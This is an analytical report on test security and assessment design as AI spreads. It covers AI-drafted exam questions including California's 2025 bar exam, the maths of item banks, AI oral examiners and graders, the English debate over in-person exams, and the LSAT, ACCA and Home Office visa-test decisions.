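| Mental health emergencies | Managing emotional distress | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Immunisation | Conducting a well-adult visit | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Of the 12 combinations of topic and AI system, three scored above 0.65 on BioBERT and nine on PubMedBERT, so the choice of measuring tool matters a great deal. Similarity was highest where the public description practically named the exam topic, which explains the order of the topics. The AI systems that wrote about well-adult visits had no particular reason to write about vaccines. High scores may therefore mostly reflect a shared subject, which any two textbook questions about hypertension would also have.

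The study compared AI-written questions only with each other, not with live ones, so it does not show that public information is enough to approximate secret items. It does support the narrower concern that a board using AI to draft live items may get questions close to those candidates can generate at home, especially on narrow topics. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write the clinical scenario and use AI only for refinement, and that boards keep practice items separate from live ones and check new items for similarity.

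AI-made imitations also have limits for candidates. Claude's ten questions on hypertension had an average similarity to one another of 0.93 on BioBERT and 0.98 on PubMedBERT, so a candidate who asked for ten questions got nearly the same question ten times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that working through thousands of good imitations may amount to intensive studying. A better test of the imitations' value would give them to one group and ordinary practice material to another, then compare the groups' scores on live items.

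### The arithmetic of a larger bank

Suppose thieves hold 200 live items, and each candidate gets 50 items drawn at random. On average,

leaked items on a test = 50 × 200 / items in the bank

A candidate who has bought the stolen items will recognise ten on the test if the bank holds 1,000 items, and one if it holds 10,000. A candidate who would have got half of these right anyway gains five marks in the first case and half a mark in the second.

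This assumes that the thieves' collection stays the same size. If 40 people each remembered an entire test, they would collect about 870 of the 1,000 items in the small bank and about 1,820 of the 10,000 in the large one. A buyer would then know about 44 of the 50 items on a test from the small bank and about nine on a test from the large one, so even a large bank needs new items while thieves are active.

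Adaptive tests weaken the protection because they do not draw items at random. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 items are close enough to the pass mark to be given to a borderline candidate. If the thieves were also borderline candidates, all 200 stolen items come from that 1,000, and the next borderline candidate will again recognise about ten out of 50. Items stolen by candidates of very different ability would be less useful to this candidate. A provider can limit how often the computer uses each item, though this makes scores somewhat less precise, and it can concentrate new items at the difficulty levels most candidates need.

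### Trial answers for new items

Even if AI drafts the items quickly, expanding a bank from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 3.6 million trial answers at the nursing exam's minimum of 400 per new item. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the multiple-choice section of most American bar exams, places 25 unscored questions among 175 scored ones, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). At 25 trial items per candidate, the expansion would need 144,000 candidates, all of whom would see items before those items counted toward anyone's score.

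The fewer answers a provider collects for an item, the less precisely it can estimate the item's difficulty. For an item that half of candidates get right, the standard error under the Rasch model is about 2/√n logits, where n is the number of answers. That is 0.1 with 400 answers and 0.45 with 20.

One possible shortcut is to write many versions of the same problem and assume that they are equally hard. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) used AI to produce 666 physics problems in 29 banks. The problems in each bank test the same concept with different stories and numbers. In one version a traveller drags a backpack along a road, and in another a dog pulls a sled over ice. Instructors set limits, such as a force angle between 10 and 60 degrees. The AI ran code to calculate the values, and a physicist reviewed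 each bank.

More than 220 students then took three supervised midterms with problems drawn at random from 20 of these banks. In 15 of the 20, a statistical test found no difference in difficulty between versions. This is limited evidence that the versions were equally hard, because each had only about five to 20 answers. If seven of ten students solve a problem, its true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Success rates within a bank had an average standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 14 with ten answers per version. The results therefore fit equal difficulty well, but the versions could still differ enough to matter when a candidate gets only one.

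Students had the full banks for practice one to three weeks before each exam. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which exams drawn from large enough open banks still separated strong students from weak ones. Stealing items from an open bank gives no advantage, since everyone has them. Open banks are better suited to problems that candidates must work out than to factual questions, where candidates could learn the answers instead of the subject. They also don't prevent candidates from getting help from AI during the test.

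Liu and colleagues also tried 17 small open language models as stand-ins for students. They could compare the models' answers with students' answers for 13 banks, three of which had uneven difficulty according to the students' answers. The models' answers identified two of these three and wrongly flagged two others. The models were more useful for finding unclear wording. For example, a problem about a stunt performer's 15-metre fall did not specify whether the height was measured from the ground or from the compressed mat, and students had asked about this during the exam.

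### Predicting which items will fail

Software could also discard weak drafts before people spend time on them. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, trained a language model on 52,759 English and maths items from American state school tests. Smarter Balanced, the test provider where Maeda works, had permanently rejected 34% of the items, some after review and others after trials with pupils, so the model predicted whether an item would pass both stages.

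The model classified 75% of the items correctly, a modest improvement on the 66% it would have achieved by accepting every item. It caught 64% of the rejected items and wrongly flagged 19% of the good ones. With a stricter threshold, it caught 90% of the bad ones but wrongly flagged 58% of the good ones. If 340 of 1,000 drafts were bad, the stricter threshold would leave reviewers with about 311 drafts, 34 of them bad. It would also discard about 383 good drafts, which matters little if AI can write more at almost no cost.

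A provider could not rely on this filter alone. It caught only 27% of the items rejected over bias, fairness or accessibility, and it worked much better on maths items than on English ones, perhaps because the researchers left out the reading passages. It also tended to flag difficult items, so a provider that followed its flags closely could run short of the hard items an adaptive test needs for strong candidates. Maeda and Lu did not test the filter separately on AI-written drafts, whose faults may differ from those in the provider's records.

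### California's bar exam of February 2025

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, used AI-drafted questions without this kind of preparation. To save money, it wanted to let candidates take the exam at home, which the NCBE did not allow with its questions. In August 2024 it hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new questions for an exam six months away, although the NCBE may take up to three years to develop its own, according to the auditor. That autumn, State Bar staff found that they were short of questions on some topics and asked ACS Ventures, the exam's statistical consultants, to write more, and ACS used ChatGPT to do so.

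The State Bar of California first disclosed this on 21 April 2025, nearly two months after the exam, far down in a notice about scoring. Staff had not told the executive director or the board. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reported that the state's Supreme Court, which must approve major changes to the exam, had not known either. The court accepted the scoring on 2 May but said it "remains concerned" about the drafting process, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). The court also ordered the State Bar to return to the NCBE's questions for the July exam.

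Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the University of California, Irvine's law school, told the ABA Journal that using questions drafted by non-lawyers was "irresponsible and reckless". The auditor thought using AI was not inherently a problem, but said the State Bar had introduced it without a clear process or proper oversight.

The California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026) compares the exam's three sources of questions. The third source was a stock of questions written for the State Bar's first-year law exam. The table also gives the number of questions with negative discrimination, which comes from the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*.

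| | AI-drafted | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Flagged for statistical problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

A question has negative discrimination when candidates who did badly on the whole exam were more likely to get it right than those who did well. On one AI-drafted criminal law question, 34% of candidates chose the official answer and 50% chose another option, and stronger candidates were less likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer. Such a question may have a wrong or misleading answer key.

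The difference between the AI-drafted questions and the others is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not be the only cause. Nearly half of the AI-drafted questions covered criminal law, where staff were filling a gap in a hurry. AI-drafted questions had also done well in a trial the previous November, when 11 of the 14 were among the best 35, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 35. The State Bar's legal expert later found six questions on the exam that might be legally inaccurate, and the State Bar's tables show that none of them were AI-drafted. The auditor criticised an apparent conflict of interest because ACS wrote the AI-drafted questions, ran the review panels and analysed the results, although ACS's analysis was unfavourable to its own questions.

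Review and pretesting failed for questions from every source. The State Bar pretested only 35 of the 200 questions. It assigned one legal expert to all seven subjects, whereas the NCBE uses two per subject. In its request to the court, the State Bar said that an expert had reviewed every question, but the auditor found that 23 had gone into the exam without that review. The expert checked the full set only 12 days before the exam, too late to change anything. The State Bar later excluded all six doubtful questions from scoring.

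The worst failures on exam day were unrelated to AI. Meazure Learning, the trading name of ProctorU, ran the exam both at home and in test centres. In a survey answered by about two-thirds of the 4,231 candidates, 53% reported crashes and 57% reported freezes. More than two-thirds of respondents said they could not copy and paste, which they needed to do for the practical writing task. Echelman (2026) reported in *Audit* that candidates could at one point see other people's answers. Similar crashes had occurred in the November trial. Meazure blamed candidates' computers, and the State Bar did not test the company's servers before the real exam. The auditor did not interview Meazure or examine its records.

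To make up for these problems, the State Bar lowered the pass mark, estimated scores for missing answers and made two changes to the marking of written work. The pass rate rose from about 36% to 65%. The 23 AI-drafted questions made up 13% of the scored multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice was half of the exam, so the AI-drafted questions carried only about 7% of the total marks. Even if they had measured nothing, they would have undermined the meaning of a pass much less than the platform's failures and the later adjustments did.

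The exam cost the State Bar $5.1 million, and refunds and fee waivers reduced its revenue by at least $4 million. The State Bar sued Meazure and settled in 2026 (Law360, *Deal Reached In California Bar Exam Class Action*). Candidates agreed to a separate $1.35 million settlement that requires Meazure to complete quality checks before it proctors future bar exams (Law360, *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*). The State Bar now requires its board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft bar exam questions. It has also asked the Supreme Court to adopt the NCBE's new exam from July 2028, which could end the State Bar's own question writing.

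## Trials of oral, interactive and AI-permitted tasks

A larger item bank makes stolen items less useful, but it doesn't stop test takers from getting help during the test. Some universities and test providers have tried changing the task instead.

| Task | How it runs | Main threat it addresses | What it adds to a written item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral exam | A person asks questions and follows up on the answers | Help during the test | Whether candidates can explain and defend an answer |
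| AI examiner | Software asks the questions, by voice or in writing, and often grades the conversation | Preknowledge, because every conversation differs | Much the same, at lower cost |
| AI-permitted task | Candidates use AI under stated conditions | Change in the ability worth testing | How well candidates direct and correct an AI system |

### Oral exams with human examiners

In an oral exam, often called a viva, an examiner asks about a topic or the candidate's own work and probes any vague answers. One reason for the renewed interest is that students hand in work they cannot fully explain, according to Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026). Gecker (2026) of the Associated Press reports that biomedical engineering students at Cornell University now defend an assignment by talking to an instructor, without a laptop or even a pen.

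The main weakness of oral exams is that examiners differ in strictness. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a study of the MRCP(UK), a clinical exam that doctors take on the way to becoming specialist physicians. Whether a candidate met a strict or a lenient examiner changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. If the same rate applied to a test with 500,000 candidates, about 20,000 results would depend on the examiner, though the real number would depend on how many candidates were close to the pass mark. A tight script and a shared rubric make examiners more consistent, but an examiner who only reads from a script can't follow up on a vague answer, which was the reason for holding an oral exam.

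In large computing courses that used oral exams, students' stress fell after their first one. People who sit a licensing or visa test only once would not get that benefit unless the provider offered a rehearsal.

In-person oral exams make secret help difficult, but AI glasses may soon make it easier. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who considers a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg". An examiner facing one candidate should notice such glasses more easily than an invigilator watching a hall, but that is an untested guess.

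### What an oral for 500,000 candidates would cost

In a test the size of the Korean entrance exam, one 20-minute oral for each candidate would take

500,000 × 20 / 60 ≈ 167,000 examiner hours

If each examiner held orals for six hours a day, the provider would need about 1,400 examiners to finish within 20 working days. All of them would need training, and differences in strictness would be hard to control across such a large group.

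In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) estimate that human graders cost $25 an hour and their AI examiner costs about $0.11 a minute, including the voice service and grading. Challen and Zilles's typed AI exam cost about $0.27 per conversation. The table shows the costs for 500,000 candidates at these rates.

| Examiner | Cost per candidate | Total |
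|---|---|---|
| Two people | $16.67 | $8.3 million |
| One person | $8.33 | $4.2 million |
| AI, spoken | $2.20 | $1.1 million |
| AI, typed | $0.27 | $0.1 million |

These figures leave out rooms, proctors, scheduling and question writing. Doctors or lawyers would charge far more than $25 an hour, so the cost gap between people and AI would be wider for a professional licensing exam.

A provider could give orals to only some candidates. *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating* (Brumby, Cox and colleagues) argues for vivas with a sample of students. Examining a random 5% of 500,000 candidates would take about 8,300 hours, but 95% of cheats would not be examined. Calling in flagged candidates would be more efficient. If 0.5% of candidates cheat, and a text detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 7,000 people would need an oral, which would take 2,300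 hours. They would include 2,000 of the 2,500 cheats, compared with about 125 in the random sample. The oral would also give the roughly 5,000 honest people who were flagged a chance to clear themselves, if it took place before they forgot what they wrote.

### How an AI examiner works

The simplest AI viva is a single chatbot with instructions. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) describes a viva simulator built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It takes in a student's essay, asks four or five typed questions about it, and produces a written judgement of whether the student wrote it, with a score from 0 to 100. A human examiner gets the transcript and makes the final decision.

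The one conversation in the paper is with Drake, who defended an essay written at Oxford in 2012 and scored 95. It shows that the software can ask relevant questions, but it provides little evidence of whether the simulator would catch an impostor, because none took part. The software also praised the answers too readily and cited page numbers although it had received only plain text.

Challen and Zilles, computer scientists at the University of Illinois, use two chatbots to question and mark students, because a single chatbot that has the right answers may give them away. The student talks only to the interviewer, which does not have the answers. The evaluator has the marking criteria and the reference answers. After each message, it updates the student's marks and tells the interviewer what kind of question to ask next.

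The marks depend on how much prompting a student needed, which a written item can't show. In a question about the Turing test, a student gets full credit for volunteering that it involves an interrogator, a person and a machine, but only partial credit for mentioning them when asked who takes part.

Before using the system in a course, Challen and Zilles ran it on 11 simulated students, six of whom tried to trick the examiner. They invented a scientific procedure for these trials because an AI system playing an ignorant student can give correct answers about a real topic. After some revisions, all 11 received the correct grades. Real students on a small AI literacy course then made 41 graded attempts, which did not count towards their results.

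Ipeirotis and Rizakos gave a spoken final exam in a New York University course on managing AI products, to 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. One software agent checked the student's identity, a second asked about the student's own project, and a third discussed a case study from the course. Three AI models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then graded the transcript separately and revised their scores after reading one another's reasons.

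### Agreement between graders

At Illinois, a second AI model regraded the transcripts without seeing the original grades. The two sets of grades matched exactly in 35% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four grades at random. The original evaluator gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, and the second model gave it to two.

When the original model regraded the finished transcripts, its new grades differed from its first ones about as often, so the choice of model was not the cause. The grades given during the conversation were too generous to students who answered only after detailed hints. Challen and Zilles reproduced the error with a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing, and who received the top grade when it should have received the second-highest at best. They now plan to base the final grade on a second reading of the whole transcript.

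They also regraded ten transcripts themselves and agreed with each other on six. The two AI graders that had read whole transcripts agreed on seven of the same ten. AI graders may therefore be about as consistent as people, but ten conversations are too few to be sure, and the sample included unusually many disputed cases.

The NYU trial measured agreement among the three models with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.80 is the usual threshold for good agreement. After the models read one another's reasons, alpha rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in the first cohort and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the second.

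The agreement figures from after the models conferred look good enough for an exam, but markers who confer will naturally agree more. The figures from before they conferred are a better guide to how much a student's score depends on which model marks it. In the first cohort, Google's model initially gave an average of 16.3 out of 20, while Anthropic's gave 13.0.

The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 exams in that cohort. The instructor's grades were closest to those of Google's model, the most lenient, but after reading the evidence from the stricter models the instructor accepted most of their scores. Those scores may have been correct, or the evidence for them may only have been persuasive. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this check informal and leave a blinded comparison with expert graders to future work. A test provider would need that comparison, and a correlation with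 scores from an established test, to know what the grades mean.

One proposed rule would send an exam to a human marker whenever the models still disagree by more than a set amount. In spring 2026 this rule picked out one student of 37, or about 3%. At that rate, 15,000 of 500,000 candidates would need a human marker, but with so few students the true rate could be as high as 14%, or 70,000 candidates.

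### What candidates thought of it

Most of the NYU students answered a survey before they got their grades.

| Students' answers | Autumn 2025 (30 students) | Spring 2026 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| It tested my actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| The examiner felt fair | 33% | 56% |
| It was more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| I would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |
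| I would prefer an oral exam with a person | 27% | 19% |
| I would prefer an oral exam with AI | 13% | 25% |

The first cohort disliked the exam for several reasons. The examiner asked two or more questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns. It interrupted after five seconds of silence, when students were often still thinking. Students also found its voice, copied from a professor's conference speech, aggressive. For the second cohort, Ipeirotis and Rizakos chose a calmer voice and added a check that cut the share of turns with multiple questions to 11%. Students still complained about interruptions, although the limit had risen to 15 seconds.

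Another fault would be more serious in a high-stakes test. The AI examiner was instructed to choose one of eight case studies at random, but in the first week it chose the same one in six of seven exams. Since students could sit the exam at any time over nine days, early candidates could have told later ones what to prepare. In spring 2026, ordinary code chose the case instead, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

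Some students who had exam adjustments because of anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than a normal exam, but an international student said the hard part was putting thoughts into English under pressure. An English test is supposed to measure that difficulty, but in a test for engineers or accountants it would lower scores for a reason unrelated to the job.

### Outside help with AI examiners

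An AI examiner does not stop a candidate from using another AI system. Church and colleagues recognise that a student who had AI write an essay could also have it answer questions about the essay, so students need to use the simulator in a supervised room with secure computers. Challen and Zilles reached the same conclusion. In May 2026 they ran their exam as a single, timed sitting on locked-down university computers with proctors, which showed that the format can be run in an ordinary test centre.

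The NYU students took their exam wherever they liked and recorded themselves by webcam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos required the recording partly to deter outside help, but they did not ask anyone to cheat, so the trial gives no detection rate. Having to speak aloud may not do much to prevent cheating, since current AI systems can follow a conversation and reply almost at once. The 30 seconds of silence that Ipeirotis and Rizakos now plan to allow would make the exam fairer by giving candidates more time to think, but it would also give them more time to receive help. The trials of remote proctoring give little reason to expect a webcam to prevent this.

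### Evidence from standardised tests

The trials above involved fewer than 100 students, all in university courses. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite a study by Jabarian and Henkel, which found that AI voice interviewers can match or exceed human interviewers in hiring. But employers choose between applicants and do not have to place everyone on a fixed scale.

Duolingo added a similar task, Interactive Speaking, to its English test in 2025. Candidates talk with software that adapts its questions to their answers. In a blog post, Duolingo reports that early data show a better experience for candidates and a richer sample of their language. The post gives no figures for the task, and it markets the company's own product. It also cites a comparison in which candidates felt less anxious taking the Duolingo test at home than taking the TOEFL or IELTS, but that comparison covers the whole test.

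Duolingo also claims that the task is fair and secure by design because software generates each question and its scoring rubric individually. Unique questions protect against preknowledge but not against live help, for which Duolingo still relies on its proctors. Unique questions also make fairness harder to demonstrate, because no question gets the hundreds of answers that the nursing exam uses to estimate difficulty. Duolingo would have to show that two candidates of equal ability get the same score from different conversations, for example by having the same people take the task twice.

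### Tasks that allow AI

AI-permitted tasks have been proposed more often than tested. Gui's restricted assistant and Xi's two-draft essay, which both address the argument over which ability to test, have not been tried. The Norwegian take-home exam, in which students could use any AI system, is the closest thing to field evidence, but its results do not show how much the AI contributed.

Some universities have adopted the format anyway. The University of Bath has a "two lane" rule, under which an assessment must either take place in a closed setting without AI or be designed on the assumption that students will use it. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) say in *Making AI work for students* that this has made Bath's assessments more resilient, but they give no measurements.

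Adding an oral exam could make AI-permitted tasks more informative. Suppose candidates who can't do the human part of a task still pass half the time by submitting the AI's reply. If they must then explain the work to an examiner, and one in five can bluff through, only 10% would pass both stages (0.5 × 0.2). This lowers what Peh and colleagues call the AI floor from 0.5 to 0.1. For a candidate with an even chance of doing the human part, the item then loses about 18% of its information instead of two thirds. This assumes that competent candidates never fail the oral through nerves, and that passing the task with the AI's reply and bluffing through the oral are independent. The NYU exam, in which students discussed their own projects, resembles this combination.

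### The November 2026 dispute over in-person exams

On 11 November 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, published research on AI with Advance HE, an organisation that supports university teaching, along with new guidance. The research drew on more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions, according to McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education* (2026). Times Higher Education reported that the regulator was urging universities to consider going back to in-person and closed-book exams (*OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’*, 2026).

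The regulator argues that AI can now complete unsupervised coursework for students who lack the knowledge it is meant to show. Fleming, its strategy director, and Harrison-Graves of Advance HE conclude that good assessment will often need to keep AI out, through exams, presentations, performances or practical tests. Fleming has also said that AI detectors are too unreliable for disciplinary decisions, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which summarised a Financial Times report. Universities that fail to prevent misuse could face fines. Turner (2026), in *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams*, a headline that names the wrong regulator, reported that Josh Freeman, who also works for the regulator, said students who can pay for better AI may get better grades.

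Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person exams "the worst thing we could do", arguing that going back to analogue methods tests students' skills poorly (*Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, Times Higher Education, 2026). According to ifeng's summary, Universities UK, which represents the universities, said that many had already introduced more in-person exams, orals and controlled uses of AI, and that different subjects need different methods.

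The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once and encourages realistic assessments that include AI. The regulator counts presentations and vivas as secure, so a university could follow its advice without holding exams in a hall.

The regulator's priority is to be sure that the student did the work, while Coate worries that a secure exam will measure the wrong thing. Neither side has a trial that compares the formats. The regulator's research collected opinions and experiences, and the Norwegian course that moved its exam into a hall changed too many things at once. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*, 70% of universities plan to keep using unsupervised online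 exams.

The regulator's argument is more pressing for test providers, because they cannot watch candidates over a whole course. Coate's objection still applies to what providers test in the exam room, and an oral exam or a controlled AI task could address part of it.

School exams in England are moving in the same direction. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent by the school exams regulator a week later, promises proposals to change the coursework in history and English A-levels, the exams students take before university. It announces no trial of a replacement. It also tells exam boards to ensure staff are trained by summer 2027 to spot wearable technology, because moving an assessment into an exam hall no longer guarantees that candidates work alone.

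## Providers' decisions: the LSAT, ACCA and the UK visa test

Test providers have flags, complaints and investigation files that outside researchers never see, so their decisions about where candidates may sit a test are a kind of evidence. Those decisions also depend on fees, contracts and the price of test centres. Between November 2025 and August 2026, two providers brought nearly all their candidates back to test centres, while the British government was looking for a supplier for a visa test that people would take at home.

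### The LSAT's return to test centres

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, had let candidates choose between testing at home and at a test centre since August 2023, according to WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026). In February 2026 LSAC announced that almost all candidates would have to test at a centre from August. Krinsky, an LSAC executive vice president, gave its reasons in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*. Test centres would help to deter people who try to undermine the test. They would also spare candidates trouble, because most of the small number who could not finish had been testing at home. There would also be fewer score holds, which can delay results considerably.

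Krinsky did not mention AI. ABA Journal links the move to a scandal over services that helped people cheat on the home test in mainland China. LSAC has no test centres there, and it stopped testing on the mainland after October 2025. FindLaw quotes Steve Addicott of Caveon as saying that cheating rings photograph exams both at home and in test centres, and sometimes answer the questions through the candidate's own computer. Such a ring could use AI to answer the questions, but it mainly needs organised people. The decision is good evidence that LSAC found its home test hard to secure, but only weak evidence that AI was the reason.

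### Why more score holds need not mean more cheating

The only figures Krinsky gave about security concern score holds. Home candidates made up about 40% of all candidates but accounted for the majority of holds. If h is the share of holds that fell on home candidates, then

home hold rate / centre hold rate = (h / 0.4) / ((1 − h) / 0.6) = 1.5 × h / (1 − h)

Home candidates accounted for a majority of held scores, so they were at least 1.5 times as likely as centre candidates to have their score held. LSAC has not given their exact share of held scores, but the ratio would be 2.25 if it were 60% and 4.5 if it were 75%.

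A higher hold rate can come from more cheating or from more false alarms. Suppose 2% of candidates cheat in each setting, and LSAC holds half of those cheaters' scores. If it also holds the scores of 0.5% of honest candidates in centres and 1.3% of those at home, the hold rates are about 1.5% and 2.3%. That gives the ratio of 1.5 with no difference in cheating. A home test has more possible causes of false alarms, such as a dropped connection, a relative who walks in, or a corner of the room that the camera cannot see.

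The mix of candidates who test at home can also affect the share of scores held. Candidates in mainland China, for example, could sit the LSAT only remotely. Suppose that 600 candidates use a centre and 400 test at home, including 40 in a country where cheating services are common. The provider holds 10% of the scores from that country and 1% of all others. On average, it would hold six scores from the centre candidates and 7.6 from the home candidates, so the hold rate would be nearly twice as high at home. Yet the other 360 home candidates would be no more likely to have a score held than the centre candidates. LSAC has not said whether its figure includes the Chinese sittings.

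The holds could also understate the problem. Suppose LSAC detected only a quarter of the cheats at home and half of those in centres, and wrongly held 0.5% of honest candidates' scores in both. A hold rate 1.5 times as high at home would then mean that about 7% of home candidates cheated, compared with 2% in centres. Outsiders can't choose between these readings without knowing how many holds in each setting ended in a released score and how many in a cancellation. Krinsky presented holds mainly as a delay for candidates, and the published figure doesn't support a stronger claim.

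Total holds should now fall even if cheating does not. If the hold rate depends on the setting, the old average was at least 1.2 times the centre rate (0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5), so moving everyone to centres would remove at least a sixth of all holds.

### The first sittings since the move

The first sitting under the new rule ran from 5 to 8 August 2026. LSAC aimed to have more than 32,000 seats, about a fifth more than the number of people who had taken the test a year before. In LSAC's podcast *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), recorded in July, Krinsky reported that registrations were up about 5% on August 2025. If attendance grew at the same rate, about 27,900 people took the test. There was no visible sign that the rule put people off, but law school applicants had risen by 8.7% over the year, so the loss of a few hundred candidates would be hard to see in the total.

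*Exam Feedback*, by Test Ninjas, a company that sells LSAT preparation, describes a display fault at the August sitting that removed the dividers between sections for some candidates, after which LSAC extended its window for complaints and granted retakes. LSAC also introduced new test software at that sitting, partly for security, so comparisons of cheating before and after August will find it hard to separate the effect of the centres from that of the software.

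Scores offer another possible test. Mike Spivey, an admissions consultant, told ABA Journal that it would be interesting to see how many people reach the top scores in future. If home cheating had produced many of them, their number should drop. Statistics from LSAC on people applying to start law school in 2027 show no such drop:

| Applicant's highest score | A year earlier | Current year | Change |
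|---|---|---|---|
| 160–169 | 5,812 | 6,106 | +5% |
| 170–179 | 3,036 | 3,304 | +9% |
| 180 (the maximum) | 88 | 136 | +55% |

These figures cannot settle the question, however, because many of these applicants may have earned their highest score before August, some of them at home. The applicant pool has also grown. A fairer comparison would use only scores from the August 2025 and August 2026 sittings, split by where people took the test. LSAC has this data but does not appear to have published it.

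### ACCA's published reasons and its chief executive's

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) is a professional body based in Britain with nearly 260,000 members and more than 500,000 students. According to its question-and-answer page for students, *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams*, ACCA stopped selling home sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its fixed-date exams into centres from March 2026. It says it made the change because, "as technology evolves", it has concerns about the security of remote exams. ACCA does not name AI or give any figures on cheating.

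ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times. ACCA's page presents the threat as mostly in the future, but The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* quotes her as saying that the sophistication of cheating systems was outpacing the possible safeguards. The headline goes further than either by blaming AI, which Brand's quoted remarks do not mention. The article's specific evidence on AI is a story about a student's friend who photographed exam questions and gave them to a chatbot, and a study in which AI models passed the exam for chartered financial analysts. AI is the obvious reading of "technology", but a second-hand story about one candidate does not show how many were doing this.

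The headline also overstates the change, because ACCA still offers some exams at home. Students can sit exams remotely in countries where ACCA has no exam centre, and its Professional Diploma in Sustainability remains remote everywhere. Students who had already bought a home sitting could use it until it expired. ACCA says its regulators fully endorse the security procedures for the remaining remote exams.

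Procedures that are good enough for a student in a country without a centre ought to be good enough for everyone. ACCA's answer is that running fewer remote exams makes it easier to keep the procedures effective. This makes sense if skilled reviewers are scarce, because a provider that cut its remote exams by 90% and kept the same staff could spend ten times as long on each session. The extra time helps less if the cheating leaves nothing to see on camera.

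Another large accountancy body, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, was still offering some online exams at the time of The Decoder's article, although it had reported a rise in fraud. It and ACCA face much the same technology, so something else must explain the difference, such as what each would lose by stopping online exams. ACCA had little to lose, since the vast majority of its students already sat their exams at its centres in more than 90 countries. LSAC had to find test-centre seats for four candidates in ten. On that measure, the LSAT decision is stronger evidence of how seriously the provider took the problem.

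### Why the Home Office wants a remote visa test

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, requires people on some visa routes to prove their English. They currently take tests owned and run by outside organisations, including a version of IELTS. The ministry wants to replace these with its own Home Office English Language Test (HOELT), which a contractor would build and run.

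The plan for the visa test moved further towards remote testing over time. In July 2025 the Home Office asked companies how developed remote testing was, and The PIE News' *HOELT tender explores digital tests* (2025) reported that the ministry had already cut the contract's estimated value from £1.13 billion to £680 million. That September, Home Office (2025) described a service that would mainly use remote proctoring, with test centres where this was not feasible. By the tender notice of 28 November, the Home Office was asking for a "fully remote" service, in which applicants take the test wherever they choose as long as conditions are secure. The September and November notices gave the same estimated value of £816 million with VAT over up to eight years.

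In the Home Office's *Immigration* (2026), a written answer to the House of Lords, the minister Lord Hanson of Flint set out the ministry's reasons:

- Applicants would no longer face physical barriers to taking the test.
- Enhanced security measures would give stronger protection against fraud.
- Applicants and taxpayers would get better value for money.

Hanson acknowledged that the main risks were impersonation and unreliable results, and promised that the ministry would adopt only solutions shown to maintain the required level of assurance. In an earlier answer in February, the Home Office (2026) said that paper-based, in-person and remote tests all carry some risk of fraud. It promised up to 15 months of operational, security and technical testing, followed by two-stage identity checks and active monitoring of sessions.

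The argument on access is plausible. The ministry counts 268 test centres in 142 countries, fewer than two per country on average, so some applicants must travel a long way. The argument on fraud is harder to accept. Every method carries some risk, but the risks are not necessarily equal, and the trials of remote proctoring described earlier give no reason to expect a home test to be more secure. The 15 months of testing could provide that evidence if the ministry sends people instructed to cheat to both kinds of test and publishes how many go undetected, but it has not said that it will do so.

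The Home Office will judge whether the new test is secure, and it also stands to gain financially from it. Under the existing arrangements, the approved providers keep all the fees and the ministry receives nothing towards its costs, as the minister Mike Tapp explained in the Home Office's *English Language* (2026). The new test would bring a net gain to public funds. Tapp confirmed in a Home Office answer that April that the gain should go to the budget of UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the ministry that decides visa applications. The ministry could also get this money without remote testing, by owning a test that people take in centres.

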